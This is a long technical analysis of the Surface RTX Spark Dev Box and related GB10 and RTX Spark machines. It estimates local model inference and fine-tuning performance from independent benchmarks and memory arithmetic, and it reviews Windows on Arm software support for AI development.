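Measurements on another GB10 desktop fit this explanation. In StorageReview's *ASUS Ascent GX10 Review*, increasing simultaneous requests from one to 64 raised total throughput on long answers from 40 to 580 tokens per second for a four-bit Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 45 to 260 for gpt-oss-120b. The two models also differ in size and other ways, so the experts may not be the only cause of the gap.

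So for the developer with the leap-year bug, five attempts at a fix should finish sooner if they run in parallel than one after another. The gain will be larger with a dense model, although a dense model may be slower on a single attempt.

### Can it run 120 billion parameters with a million tokens of context?

Nvidia claims in its press release that RTX Spark can run 120-billion-parameter models "with up to 1 million tokens context", and Microsoft added "at interactive speeds" in its announcement of the Dev Box. Neither company named a model or gave a speed, and Microsoft's footnote covers only the petaflop figure.

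Nvidia most likely had Nemotron 3 Super in mind. The model has slightly more than 120 billion parameters, which matches Microsoft's "120B+", and it accepts a context of one million tokens. In a March 2026 post about local AI, Nvidia said the DGX Spark's 128 GB supports models of more than 120 billion parameters and then recommended Nemotron 3 Super for that machine. Microsoft names the same model on the Dev Box's product page, right after a sentence about running coding models of up to 120 billion parameters locally. The other well-known model of this size, gpt-oss-120b, accepts only about 131,000 tokens. This evidence doesn't prove which model Nvidia used, or that it ran a test at all.

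Nemotron 3 Super fits in memory. Its 87 GB of weights and 8.2 GB of cache total about 95 GB, which leaves roughly 17 GB of the 112 GB for working space. People have run the model on the DGX Spark. In March, Classmethod (2026) couldn't start Nvidia's four-bit version because the software didn't yet support the GB10, so it used a Q4_K_M file instead. By June, Nvidia was pointing developers to a working setup.

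A 120-billion-parameter model with a cache like Llama's would need far more than 128 GB, with 60 GB for weights and 328 GB for the cache. Even if the software compressed the cache to four bits per number, the total would be 142 GB.

Nemotron 3 Super could write fast enough to justify the word "interactive", even with a full million tokens of context. For each new token, the chip would have to read 8.2 GB of cache and 9.2 GB of weights, which would limit it to about 17 tokens, or 12 English words, per second. At 70% of that limit, the rate in the ASUS test, the model would still write faster than most people read. But an agent that has to write thousands of tokens before it finishes would feel slow.

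The wait before the first word is the bigger problem. Each token needs about 25 billion operations for the model's active parameters, so a million tokens need 25 quadrillion. At 500 teraflops this takes 51 seconds, but it leaves out attention. In each of the eight attention layers, every token has to be compared with all the tokens before it, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For a million tokens this adds about 66 quadrillion operations, more than twice as many as the parameters require. (LLM Stats writes that the KV cache grows quadratically in a model that uses only attention. The cache grows in proportion to the length; the arithmetic for attention grows quadratically.)

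Software usually computes attention in 8-bit or 16-bit precision, for which the chip's peak is 250 or 125 teraflops. At those peak speeds, processing a million-token prompt would take five to ten minutes. Nvidia's prefill result for Qwen3 14B is about a third of the chip's peak. If Nemotron 3 Super reached the same fraction of peak, a developer who pasted in a million tokens of code would wait 15 to 30 minutes for the first word of the answer.

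Developers will rarely do that in one step, because an agent usually builds up its context gradually. With the earlier text already in the cache, reading another 1,500 tokens of test results should take only a few seconds, even near the million-token mark. But if the server restarts, or drops the cache to make room for another conversation, it has to process the whole context again.

So the claim can hold for a mixture-of-experts model with a small cache, as long as "interactive" refers to the speed of generating text and excludes the time spent first processing a long prompt. NVIDIA credits the Mamba layers with making the million-token window "practical rather than theoretical", and the cache calculation supports that. Other designs can keep the cache small, for example by limiting most attention layers to recent text. A dense 120-billion-parameter model would be too slow with any size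 of cache, because reading 60 GB of weights for each token would limit it to five tokens per second.

These calculations don't measure how well a model uses such a long context. A model may accept a million tokens and still fail to use a relevant line in the middle.

### Which models can it fine-tune?

Full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, needs the most memory. For each parameter, the computer stores a gradient, which measures how a change in that parameter would affect the model's errors. Adam, the most common method for updating the parameters, also keeps two running averages for each one. A standard setup uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for the gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for the two averages.

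At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, the Dev Box's entire memory. StorageReview nevertheless lists full fine-tuning of 8-billion-parameter models among the DGX Spark's strengths. This is possible if the setup drops the precise copy and stores the averages at eight bits each, which cuts the total to six bytes per parameter, or 48 GB. Rounding errors are then more likely to make the training unstable.

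Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory use. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the original. Together they have 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original count, and only these need gradients and averages. QLoRA does the same but stores the unchanged weights at four bits each.

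The table gives approximate memory needs in gigabytes, with adapters at 1% of the model's parameters.

| Model size | Full, standard | Full, lean | LoRA, 16-bit weights | QLoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 | 48 | 17 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 432 | 162 | 58 | 18 |
| 70 billion | 1,120 | 420 | 151 | 46 |
| 120 billion | 1,920 | 720 | 259 | 79 |

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results computed from the text in each training step. They can take from a few gigabytes to several tens of gigabytes, depending mostly on how much text the computer processes at once. Software can save much of this space by discarding activations and recomputing them later, but this slows training.

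On the Dev Box, full fine-tuning is practical for models of about 8 billion parameters, or slightly more with a memory-efficient setup and short texts. LoRA should work up to about 40 billion. QLoRA leaves plenty of memory free at 70 billion and could in theory fit 120 billion. According to StorageReview's review of the ASUS Ascent GX10, Nvidia rates the GB10 platform for fine-tuning models of up to 200 billion parameters. That figure is more believable as a limit for inference, because four-bit weights at that size would take 100 GB, leaving only 12 GB for the adapter and activations after accounting for Windows.

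For the larger models, training time becomes a constraint before memory does. Suppose the bank from the earlier example has 5,000 past bug fixes of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. Training a LoRA adapter takes about four operations per parameter per token, so one pass through this data with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about a quintillion operations. If the chip sustains 50 teraflops, 40% of its theoretical 16-bit peak, the job takes six hours, or nine if the software recomputes activations.

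A 70-billion-parameter model would need 16 to 23 hours for the same pass. QLoRA doesn't shorten this, because the chip expands the four-bit weights to 16 bits before it multiplies them. Developers seldom get the settings right on the first try, and three attempts at this size could occupy the machine for most of a working week.

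## How fast are machines with the same chip in independent tests?

No independent test of the Surface RTX Spark Dev Box had turned up by early December 2026. Voltgrid News listed it as "unmeasured" on November 28 in a comparison of small AI desktops. The closest substitutes are two mini PCs that reviewers tested in November, the ASUS ProArt GR1X and the MSI EdgeMesa N. Both have an RTX Spark chip and run Windows on Arm. The ASUS is almost exactly the size of a DGX Spark and takes up to 180 watts over USB-C, according to Notebookcheck's *ProArt GR1X* (2026). That would cover the 140 watts the chip can use and leave 40 watts for the rest of the machine.

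There are many more results for the older GB10 desktops, though under Linux, and reviewers have also tested RTX Spark laptops.

Reviewers of the mini PCs mostly liked the speed but doubted that many people need it. In *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me*, Bithrey (2026) praised the ASUS for creative work and local AI. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Nvidia's RTX Spark mini PC* called the hardware "brilliant" but optional for most people. In *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje*, Łysoń (2026) judged the ASUS a computer of the future that almost nobody needs today. Łysoń tested the 64 GB version, which can't hold a model like gpt-oss-120b, so that verdict doesn't account for running such large models, the main reason to buy 128 GB.

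### One dense model on four desktops

The most useful numbers come from StorageReview, which ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model, on four desktops. It used the Q4_K_M format and the server from llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models. Voltgrid News collected the results. All speeds in the table are in tokens per second.

| Machine | Hardware for the model | System and backend | One request | Eight requests, total | Eight requests, each |
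|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | RTX Spark | Windows on Arm, CUDA | 13.1 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | RTX Spark | Windows on Arm, CUDA | 13.0 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | GB10 | Linux, CUDA | 11.0 | 35.3 | 4.4 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 card | Linux, SYCL | 19.8 | 35.4 | 4.4 |

A backend is the part of llama.cpp that sends work to a particular kind of graphics hardware. Nvidia's chips use CUDA, and the Intel card uses SYCL, an open programming standard.

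The tests also differed in prompt and answer length. The Dell and the Corsair each got 8,192-token prompts, and the Dell generated 1,024 tokens per answer. StorageReview gave no prompt or answer length for the ASUS and the MSI. Voltgrid News warns that the Windows and Linux figures aren't a matched comparison.

Even so, the ASUS and the MSI can be compared, because they ran the same test program on the same system. Their speeds differ by less than 1%, although they have different manufacturers and cases. This is what one would expect if memory bandwidth sets the speed, and it's the best reason to think the Dev Box will be about as fast.

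The RTX Spark machines were 19% faster than the Dell with one request. Faster memory in the N1X could explain about 10 percentage points of this, and prompt length could explain the rest. The Dell took 93 seconds to write 1,024 tokens, or 11 per second. If ten of those seconds went to reading the prompt, it wrote at 12.3 tokens per second, and the gap shrinks to 6%. So the test doesn't show that Windows is faster than Linux, but it gives no sign that Windows is much slower. That is mildly good news for the Dev Box, since Kampman (2026), in *MSI EdgeMesa N AI+ review*, asked readers how much they would give up for Windows.

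The Corsair's lead with one request is better supported. StorageReview also compared it with a 128 GB version of the Dell, using prompts of the same length, and measured 19.8 tokens per second on the Corsair and 11.2 on the Dell. The Intel card has a memory bandwidth of 608 GB per second, more than twice the GB10's. It was less than twice as fast because it used only about 53% of its bandwidth, while the Dell used 67%. But one card can't hold gpt-oss-120b, which takes up 65 GB.

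### Why eight requests gave only three times the output

Batching tripled the ASUS's output and less than doubled the Corsair's, although in theory it could have multiplied output by eight.

Reading the prompts may be the main cause on the Nvidia machines. With eight requests, the Dell had to read 65,536 tokens and write 8,192, which took 232 seconds at the reported speed. If each prompt again took ten seconds to read, the machine spent 80 seconds reading and wrote at 54 tokens per second for the rest. The software also matters. LMSYS's DGX Spark gained far more from batching, but LMSYS used a smaller model and SGLang, a program designed to serve many users.

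For a developer, the last column of the table matters as much as the total. Five tokens per second is about 225 English words per minute, roughly as fast as people read. That's tolerable for eight colleagues asking short questions, but an agent would need 50 minutes to write 15,000 tokens.

### The same model at more than twice the speed

Ivanov (2026), in *Does the code compile?*, ran a Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.8 27B on an ASUS Ascent GX10, a desktop with the GB10 chip and 128 GB of memory, and measured 31 tokens per second. StorageReview had measured about 11 tokens per second on the same chip, also with a Q4_K_M file.

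Ivanov's file was 18 GB, so the GB10 can read it at most 15 times per second. To write 31 tokens per second, the software had to average at least two tokens per read. It almost certainly used speculative decoding, which suits programming tasks like Ivanov's.

Nvidia measured a similar gain on the earlier Qwen3.6 27B, which ran up to twice as fast with multi-token prediction (a form of speculative decoding) and other changes to llama.cpp. Nvidia ran that test on a GeForce RTX 5090, a much faster graphics card, so the gain on an RTX Spark machine could differ.

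Older results for mixture-of-experts models may also be too low, since NVIDIA says updates to llama.cpp made these models 35% faster on average on the DGX Spark. In October 2025, LMSYS warned that its figures might become outdated because software support for the machine was still early.

These gains are larger than any slowdown the power limit is likely to cause in the Dev Box. If one RTX Spark machine is reported to be twice as fast as another, it helps to check whether the tests used the same software before attributing the difference to hardware.

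### Larger mixture-of-experts models

Testers have run gpt-oss-120b on GB10 machines more often than any other model of its size. The table gives its speeds in tokens per second for a single request.

| Test | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, DGX Spark | 1,725 | 55 |
| StorageReview, ASUS Ascent GX10 | – | 45 |
| *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025), DGX Spark, Ollama | 1,159 | 41 |
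| Ivanov, ASUS Ascent GX10, Ollama | – | 39 |

Both tests that used Ollama, a program that makes local models easy to install, measured lower speeds than Nvidia did. Prompt lengths and software versions also varied, so Ollama may not be the whole reason.

All four machines ran gpt-oss-120b well below the speed that their memory bandwidth allows. The model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, or about 2.8 GB of its 65 GB. At 273 GB per second, that allows up to 96 tokens per second. The machines reached 41% to 57% of this limit, while the dense Qwen model reached about two thirds of its own. Because the chip reads so little per token, it spends a larger share of its time on other work, such as choosing experts and starting each small calculation. Faster memory in the N1X may therefore help gpt-oss-120b less than it helps a dense model.

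*NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* also includes a PC whose GeForce RTX 4080 graphics card couldn't hold the whole model. The processor had to handle 78% of the model, and the PC wrote only 12.45 tokens per second, less than a third of the DGX Spark's speed. It read prompts at 969 tokens per second, much closer to the DGX Spark's speed.

Several older cards together can also hold the model. Dilmegani's *DGX Spark vs Mac Studio & Halo* (2025) lists reading speeds of 1,642 tokens per second on three GeForce RTX 3090 cards and 1,723 on the DGX Spark. The three cards should write faster because each has more than three times the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth, but they need a large PC and several times the power.

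Apple's computers are harder to rank. Tom's Hardware gives the Mac Studio's memory bandwidth as 546 GB per second, twice that of the DGX Spark. But in the Ollama comparison, a Mac Studio generated only 34 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, and in one test this fell to 6 as the context grew. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* reports about 45 tokens per second with the smaller gpt-oss-20b on both a DGX Spark and a Mac Mini with an M4 Pro chip. Those two machines have the same memory bandwidth, so a developer who only chats with small models gains little from the more expensive one.

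The Mac Studio's drop to 6 tokens per second is a concern for anyone who plans to run agents with long contexts. Many benchmarks use a short prompt and an empty cache. JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp Benchmarks* (2025) is more useful because it includes DGX Spark runs with, for example, 4,096 tokens already in the cache. That is still short for an agent, whose context can easily reach 70,000 tokens.

### Which model finishes the job first?

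Ivanov's test is unusual because it measured whether the code worked. Five models were given six programming tasks, one each in Rust, C++, Python, Go, TypeScript and React, and tried every task five times. A compiler and hidden tests then checked the code.

| Model | Size of file | Tokens per second | Median time | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18 GB | 31 | 54 s | 28 of 30 |
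| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 39 | 22 s | 26 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 GB | 20 | 118 s | 25 of 30 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | about 30 GB | 95 | 22 s | 17 of 30 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 17 GB | 86 | 42 s | 15 of 30 |

The two fastest writers failed almost half the time. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use only about 3 billion parameters per token.

Tokens per second also did not reliably predict waiting time. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning generated tokens more than twice as fast as gpt-oss-120b but took nearly twice as long to finish, presumably because it generated far more of them. Qwen3.8 27B generated tokens only about 20% more slowly than gpt-oss-120b but took two and a half times as long.

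The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them. gpt-oss-120b failed four times, all on the same task, a Go program that does several jobs at once. On Ivanov's first run, it solved all six tasks and looked like the clear winner.

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits only because Ivanov used a version with roughly two bits per parameter in most of the model. It still passed 25 times despite such heavy compression. But it was slow, with one attempt taking 27 minutes, and its 91 GB would leave little room for a long context on a Windows machine. On this evidence, an 18 GB model did at least as well on short tasks as models that need most of the Dev Box's memory.

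The agent that looks for the leap-year bug reads about 55,000 tokens of new text and writes 15,000. At the Ollama speeds, gpt-oss-120b would take about 47 seconds to read and six minutes to write. Qwen3.8 27B would take 19 minutes to write at the ASUS mini PC's 13.1 tokens per second, or eight minutes at Ivanov's 31. The real times would be longer, because models slow down as the conversation grows and the tests the agent runs add time.

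### What does extra power buy?

The Dev Box has a lower power limit than the ASUS mini PC, and its limit may be higher or lower than that of Microsoft's laptop. Comparing a laptop with a desktop gives a rough idea of how much the power limit affects speed.

Hunt and Bowden (2026), in *I tested NVIDIA's RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, measured the benefit of a desktop's extra wattage and cooling. AI image generation ran nearly 22% faster on the mini PC. Given the test's purpose, the slower machine was almost certainly an RTX Spark laptop, probably the Surface Laptop Ultra, which Bowden had tested a month earlier.

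Image generation is a good test of how power affects speed because it keeps the arithmetic units busy. The 22% gain also fits the rule that speed rises in proportion to something between the cube root of the power and the power itself. By that rule, going from 80 watts, the top of Nvidia's range for laptops, to 140 should make a machine 21% to 75% faster, and going from 110 watts, the reported target for the Surface Laptop Ultra, to 140 should make it 8% to 27% faster.

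For the Dev Box, the laptop's actual wattage makes a surprising difference. Suppose that power and speed are related smoothly, in a way that fits the 22% gain:

- If the laptop ran at 80 watts, a 100-watt machine would generate images about 8% faster than the laptop and 11% slower than the ASUS.
- If the laptop ran at 110 watts, a 100-watt machine would be about 8% slower than the laptop and 24% slower than the ASUS.

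So the Dev Box could be slower at image generation than a Microsoft laptop. But image generation usually takes seconds or minutes, and a laptop can exceed its long-term limit for that long. The desktop's advantage should grow on jobs that last hours.

The laptop reviews from October can't settle this. Windows Central's *I tested RTX Spark, and here's what I learned* used the top version of the Surface Laptop Ultra, but an embargo allowed only results about the chip, so the article left out the laptop's thermal performance. TechSpot reported that earlier results came from a prototype that a forum user claimed to have found by a road near Microsoft's headquarters. Manufacturers often change power settings before release, so those results are a poor guide to the finished laptop, let alone the desktop.

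Other reviewers describe the chip similarly. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, rated its graphics and AI performance best in class and its multi-core performance strong, but listed low single-thread scores as a weakness. Quijano (2026), in *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark*, also praised the graphics. Bithrey found that graphics were faster in the desktop ASUS than in any laptop version.

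The Dev Box will probably have the same single-thread weakness, because one core uses only a small part of the power budget and gains little from a desktop's higher limit. Developers will notice this in programs that can't spread their work across cores, including some test suites that an agent has to run repeatedly.

### Fine-tuning figures that are too good

Nvidia's published fine-tuning speeds for the DGX Spark can't be accepted as stated. The company reports a peak of 53,657.6 tokens per second for training a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 8B. At four operations per parameter per token, that speed would require 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, almost 14 times the chip's theoretical limit for 16-bit numbers and well above even the advertised petaflop.

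Nvidia's figure can't be the number of tokens of text the chip fully processed. Nvidia may have counted every training example at the maximum length its setup allowed, even if most were much shorter. A realistic speed, at 40% of the 16-bit limit, is about 1,600 tokens per second. A training run that should take one hour by Nvidia's number could still be running the next day.

Nvidia's peak speed for full fine-tuning of a small Llama 3.2 model, 82,739.2 tokens per second, has the same problem. Full fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter per token, so even a model with 1 billion parameters would need around 500 teraflops to reach that speed.

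### What should carry over to a 100-watt machine?

Writing speed for one user should carry over best, because it depends least on power. The table uses the estimates above and the earlier estimate that a chip does arithmetic 11% to 29% more slowly at 100 watts than at 140.

| Task | Result on a related machine | Estimate for the Dev Box |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, one request | 13.1 tokens per second, ASUS GR1X | 12 to 13 |
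| Qwen3.8 27B, eight requests | 40.0 in total, ASUS GR1X | 28 to 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b, writing | 39 to 55, GB10 machines | 39 to 60 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reading | 1,725, DGX Spark | 1,230 to 1,540 |
| Image generation | Nearly 22% faster than a laptop, ASUS GR1X | 11% to 24% slower than the ASUS |

The lower figure for one request assumes the Dev Box has the GB10's slower memory. The upper figure for generating text with gpt-oss-120b assumes faster memory and software as good as Nvidia's. Speculative decoding could raise the Qwen figures well above these ranges. If Microsoft's 100 watts has to power the whole machine, not just the chip, the results that depend on arithmetic could fall below these ranges.

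None of these tests shows how the Dev Box will behave after several hours. On the Dell, eight requests with 1,024-token answers took just under four minutes, which is too short to reveal a slowdown from heat.

A better test would run a fine-tuning job for at least three hours and record its speed every minute, along with the fan noise if there is a fan. If the job ran as fast in the third hour as it did after 20 minutes, that would support Microsoft's claim of consistent performance in long training runs. Running the same job on a Surface Laptop Ultra would show whether the desktop's cooling gives it any advantage.

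## What software comes with it, and what does Windows on Arm change for developers?

Microsoft ships the Dev Box already set up for programming. Windows 11 Pro starts with Developer Mode on, which lets a developer install unfinished apps without going through the Microsoft Store. The default command-line shell is PowerShell 7, which is newer than the one in ordinary Windows. The machine also comes with the code editor VS Code, GitHub Copilot, the version-control program Git, Python and Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser). WSL 2, which runs Linux inside Windows, is installed too, with access to the graphics processor and CUDA. Microsoft also removed Widgets, simplified the taskbar and turned on Do Not Disturb.

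Almost all of this is available for any Windows 11 PC. Developer Mode can be turned on in the settings, and the tools are free downloads, although GitHub charges for heavier use of Copilot. WSL 2 can also use the graphics processor in other PCs with a recent Nvidia card. The preinstalled setup therefore saves at most an afternoon, and a company that installs its own copy of Windows on every new PC will erase it.

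Microsoft's list of installed tools doesn't include a model server such as llama.cpp or Ollama. Copilot normally sends code to cloud models, so a developer who wants to run everything locally has to install a server and a model first.

### From download to deployment

A developer at the bank that wants a coding model trained on its own bug fixes can start most of the steps from AI Toolkit, a VS Code extension for converting, fine-tuning and evaluating models. AI Toolkit provides the menus and settings, while other programs do the calculations.

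The developer first downloads a 16-bit open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They then use PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers work in, to train a LoRA adapter on the bank's past fixes. One pass takes six to nine hours by the earlier estimate.

The next step is evaluation. If the bank kept 200 of its 5,000 fixes out of the training data, the developer can give those bugs to both the original and fine-tuned models and run the bank's tests on the repairs. If the fine-tuned model does no better, there is no point in continuing with the remaining steps.

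Conversion prepares the model for everyday use. Software merges the adapter into the weights, quantizes them and saves the result in a format that the inference program can read. The choice of format depends on where the model will run:

- **Windows ML** is a part of Windows that lets ordinary programs run models in the ONNX format. It passes the calculations to a component made for the PC's hardware. On the Dev Box this is Nvidia's TensorRT, which speeds a model up by, for example, combining several small calculations into one. Windows ML makes sense if the bank wants to build a model into a program for employees whose PCs have different chips, though 27 billion parameters would be too many for most office PCs.
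- **llama.cpp** reads the GGUF format and can act as the local model server for a coding agent. This is the simpler choice for one developer.

If 40 colleagues later need the model, the bank can move it to Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service for running models and agents. Microsoft promises that developers can do this with the tools and accounts they already use. They will want to keep the 16-bit weights and the adapter, because a file quantized for the Dev Box is rarely the best version for a data center. The bank also has to decide whether the model may leave its premises. A model fine-tuned on private code can memorize and repeat parts of it, so uploading the model carries some of the same risk as uploading the code.

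Microsoft also lists the Windows Copilot Runtime, a set of AI functions that programs can call without supplying their own model. Microsoft designed many of them for PCs with a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power chip for AI. According to *Ubuntu Has an Image for RTX Spark Laptops* (Rudra, 2026), the laptop versions of RTX Spark have an NPU and the desktop version doesn't. A developer who needs one of these functions should check that it runs on the Dev Box.

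### When to work in WSL 2

WSL 2 runs a real Linux kernel in a small virtual machine. When a Linux program calls CUDA, WSL 2 passes the call to Nvidia's Windows driver, so the developer doesn't install a separate Linux graphics driver.

For the bank's project, WSL 2 is better for fine-tuning because most training scripts come from Linux users, and some depend on packages with no Windows version. WSL 2 also suits work that will later run on a Linux server, because the developer can test it with the same commands and libraries. Windows is better for writing Windows programs, and for running llama.cpp if Windows programs will use the model.

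By default, WSL 2 can use only half of the PC's memory, but the developer can raise this limit in a settings file. It also reads files slowly from the Windows part of the drive, so large models and code repositories belong in its Linux file system.

WSL 2 doesn't get around the Arm processor, either. The Linux inside it is Arm Linux, and Linux programs need Arm versions too.

### What the Arm processor changes

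Programs compiled for Arm run at full speed. Windows runs x86 programs through an emulator called Prism, which Microsoft has tuned for RTX Spark and says will deliver "great performance". That promise is too vague to plan around, so a developer whose compiler or test suite exists only for x86 should time it under Prism before relying on the machine.

A software company can also port its program in stages. An Arm program normally can't load x86 components, such as another company's plug-in, but the Arm64EC format lets the two work together. The company can then recompile the slow parts for Arm and keep the x86 plug-in. NVIDIA's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* recommends starting with emulation and porting parts only where speed or the platform requires it.

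Prism can't translate drivers, which run inside the core of Windows. An old hardware debugger, a VPN client or a security program that needs an x86-only driver therefore won't work on the Dev Box. For the developer at the insurance company, an incompatible VPN client alone could rule out the Dev Box.

Python causes subtler problems because many of its packages contain compiled code. Maintainers publish a separate file, called a wheel, for each combination of operating system and processor. If a package has no wheel for Windows on Arm, Python's installer tries to compile the package itself, which often fails. The x86 version of Python runs under Prism and accepts x86 wheels, but one Python program can't mix x86 and Arm packages. A fine-tuning script may use a dozen compiled packages, and it can fail if just one of them has no suitable wheel.

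Containers have a similar problem, because each one packages a program with everything it needs, including code for a particular kind of processor. Popular containers for databases and web servers usually come in both Arm and x86 versions, but a company's internal ones may exist only for x86. If the test for the leap-year bug needs one of those, the developer has to rebuild it for Arm or run it through a separate Linux emulator, which is slow and generally can't give the container access to the graphics processor.

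A container built on the Dev Box is an Arm container by default, so it won't start on an x86 cloud server. To build an x86 version, the developer has to set one extra option in the build tool, and the build usually takes longer.

### Which AI software runs natively with CUDA?

AI software on Windows on Arm could not use CUDA until 2026. Microsoft's *PyTorch Arm native builds now available for Windows* (2025) announced the first ready-made builds that April. Before then, developers had to compile PyTorch themselves. The ready-made builds ran only on the CPU. In Arm's installation guide, the test program for PyTorch 2.7 prints "CUDA is not available".

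Nvidia added CUDA support for Windows on Arm shortly before the first RTX Spark PCs went on sale. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026), dated July 16, describe a preview of version 13.4 that can build programs for the platform. Three days later, Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Gets First Developer Drivers*, reported the first preview of the matching drivers. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* covers the full release, which includes the main math libraries.

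CUDA "runs natively on RTX Spark", as NVIDIA says, but each AI program also needs its own version for Windows on Arm. In late 2026, some of these versions were much further along than others.

| Software | What it does | Windows on Arm | Arm Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Runs quantized models | Native; worked with CUDA in StorageReview's tests | Worked with CUDA on GB10 desktops |
| Ollama | Makes local models easy to install | Native version | Worked on GB10 desktops |
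| PyTorch with CUDA | Trains and runs models | Pre-release builds from Nvidia | Standard release since version 2.11 |
| Torch-TensorRT-RTX | Speeds up PyTorch models on RTX hardware | Developers compile it themselves | – |
| vLLM | Serves models to many users | Not on Nvidia's list of native tools | Worked on an N1X laptop |
| CUDA-GDB | Finds faults in CUDA programs | No version in the July preview | Available |

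Training a model is harder than running one because it depends on PyTorch. The PyTorch builds for Windows on Arm are "nightlies", which are released automatically with less testing than normal releases. Nvidia hosts them on its own server instead of PyPI, where Python's installer normally looks. The available build works only with Python 3.13, according to PyTorch's *Building Torch-TensorRT-RTX for Windows ARM64*. A project that requires an older Python version or a particular PyTorch release may fail to install. The usual installation command could also install a CPU-only build, which a developer might not notice until the first training run is very slow.

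NVIDIA's *RTX Spark Developer Preview* listed among its known issues a graphics timeout that could freeze or restart the computer during PyTorch's automated build and test runs. Those runs are more demanding than ordinary fine-tuning. NVIDIA published the list before the PCs went on sale, so it may have fixed the fault since then. A buyer who plans to compile PyTorch should still try it while the machine can be returned.

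The same list included slow transfers from ordinary memory to the graphics processor. Most CUDA programs were written for PCs with separate graphics cards, so they copy their data even on a machine with shared memory, where the hardware doesn't require it. NVIDIA's workaround is to use page-locked memory, which Windows can't move to the drive, but developers have to change the program to use it.

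Programmers who write their own CUDA code also had no native Nvidia debugger for Windows on Arm in the July preview. CUDA-GDB was available only for Linux, and Nvidia's debugging and build extensions for Visual Studio were only for x86. The full release brought Nsight Systems to Windows on Arm, which shows where a program spends its time but doesn't replace a debugger.

### Is Linux the better choice?

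Linux had the clear advantage for training and serving models in late 2026. The DGX Spark runs DGX OS, a version of Ubuntu Linux, and Canonical's *NVIDIA DGX Spark* describes it as coming with Nvidia's AI software. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Software Updates* lists an environment for writing and running Python code, with CUDA and PyTorch already working together. Tom's Hardware counted the documentation and software support among the best reasons to buy the machine, because they save owners hours of searching forums.

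Arm Linux had similar packaging problems earlier. In *vLLM and PyTorch Work Together to Improve the Developer Experience on aarch64*, Kaichao You describes running into them at a hackathon in October 2024. ("aarch64" is another name for 64-bit Arm.) Developers with Nvidia's Arm servers had to get PyTorch from a special server or use other workarounds. The fix took about two years, and since PyTorch 2.11 the ordinary installation command has installed a version with CUDA. Windows on Arm still has such problems. They may be fixed faster than they were on Linux, since Nvidia is selling the chip to far more people, but a buyer today still has to deal with them.

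Some of the trouble comes from the new hardware, not only from Windows, since the DGX Spark has had faults too. One owner, CINOAdam, found in *NVML Support for DGX Spark Grace Blackwell Unified Memory* that standard monitoring tools failed because they were written for graphics cards with separate memory. One AI program couldn't detect the graphics processor at all. CINOAdam wrote a replacement library to fix this. Classmethod's failed attempt to start Nvidia's own version of Nemotron 3 Super was also on a DGX Spark.

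Windows also handles the shared memory less flexibly. Pfeiffer (2026), in *putting linux on my rtx spark laptop*, explains that Windows reserves one region for the graphics processor and another for the main processor, and lets both use a third. Changing the size of the graphics region requires a restart.

In a test that Pfeiffer cites, the French site Frandroid reserved 91 GiB of memory on a 128 GB laptop (one GiB is about 1.07 GB). CUDA programs could use 109.7 GiB (118 GB) in total, including the shared region. This slightly exceeds the 112 GB assumed earlier for models on the Dev Box, so the largest models discussed there should still fit. But the reservation leaves only 37 GiB for ordinary programs, even when no model is running. A developer who alternates between large models and large compilations may have to restart between them.

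Pfeiffer installed Arch Linux on the same laptop model and got a single 116 GiB pool of memory that both processors could use. Pfeiffer then ran a Qwen model in vLLM from an Arm container, with 68 GiB for the model and 21 GiB for its cache. Loading and preparing the model took about 16 minutes before the first request. This shows that the N1X can run Linux AI software well, but not that the same container would work in WSL 2, where Windows still controls the memory.

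Processor speed gives little reason to choose one operating system over the other. With all 20 cores busy, Pfeiffer's laptop compressed files 5% faster than an HP laptop running Windows on the same chip, and with one core it was about 1% slower. The laptops were different models, and the test settings may also have differed. Timm's Windows result for the same ASUS model is a closer comparison, and it fell within the range of Pfeiffer's three runs.

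Replacing Windows on the Dev Box is not yet a safe plan. On December 1, Nvidia announced experimental support for two versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Omarchy. *You can now run Linux on NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops* (Endicott, 2026) reported that owners can install either one alongside Windows and use tools such as Ollama, and the headline also lists mini PCs as supported. But Rudra lists only eight machines as compatible with the Ubuntu version, all of them laptops and none of them a Surface.

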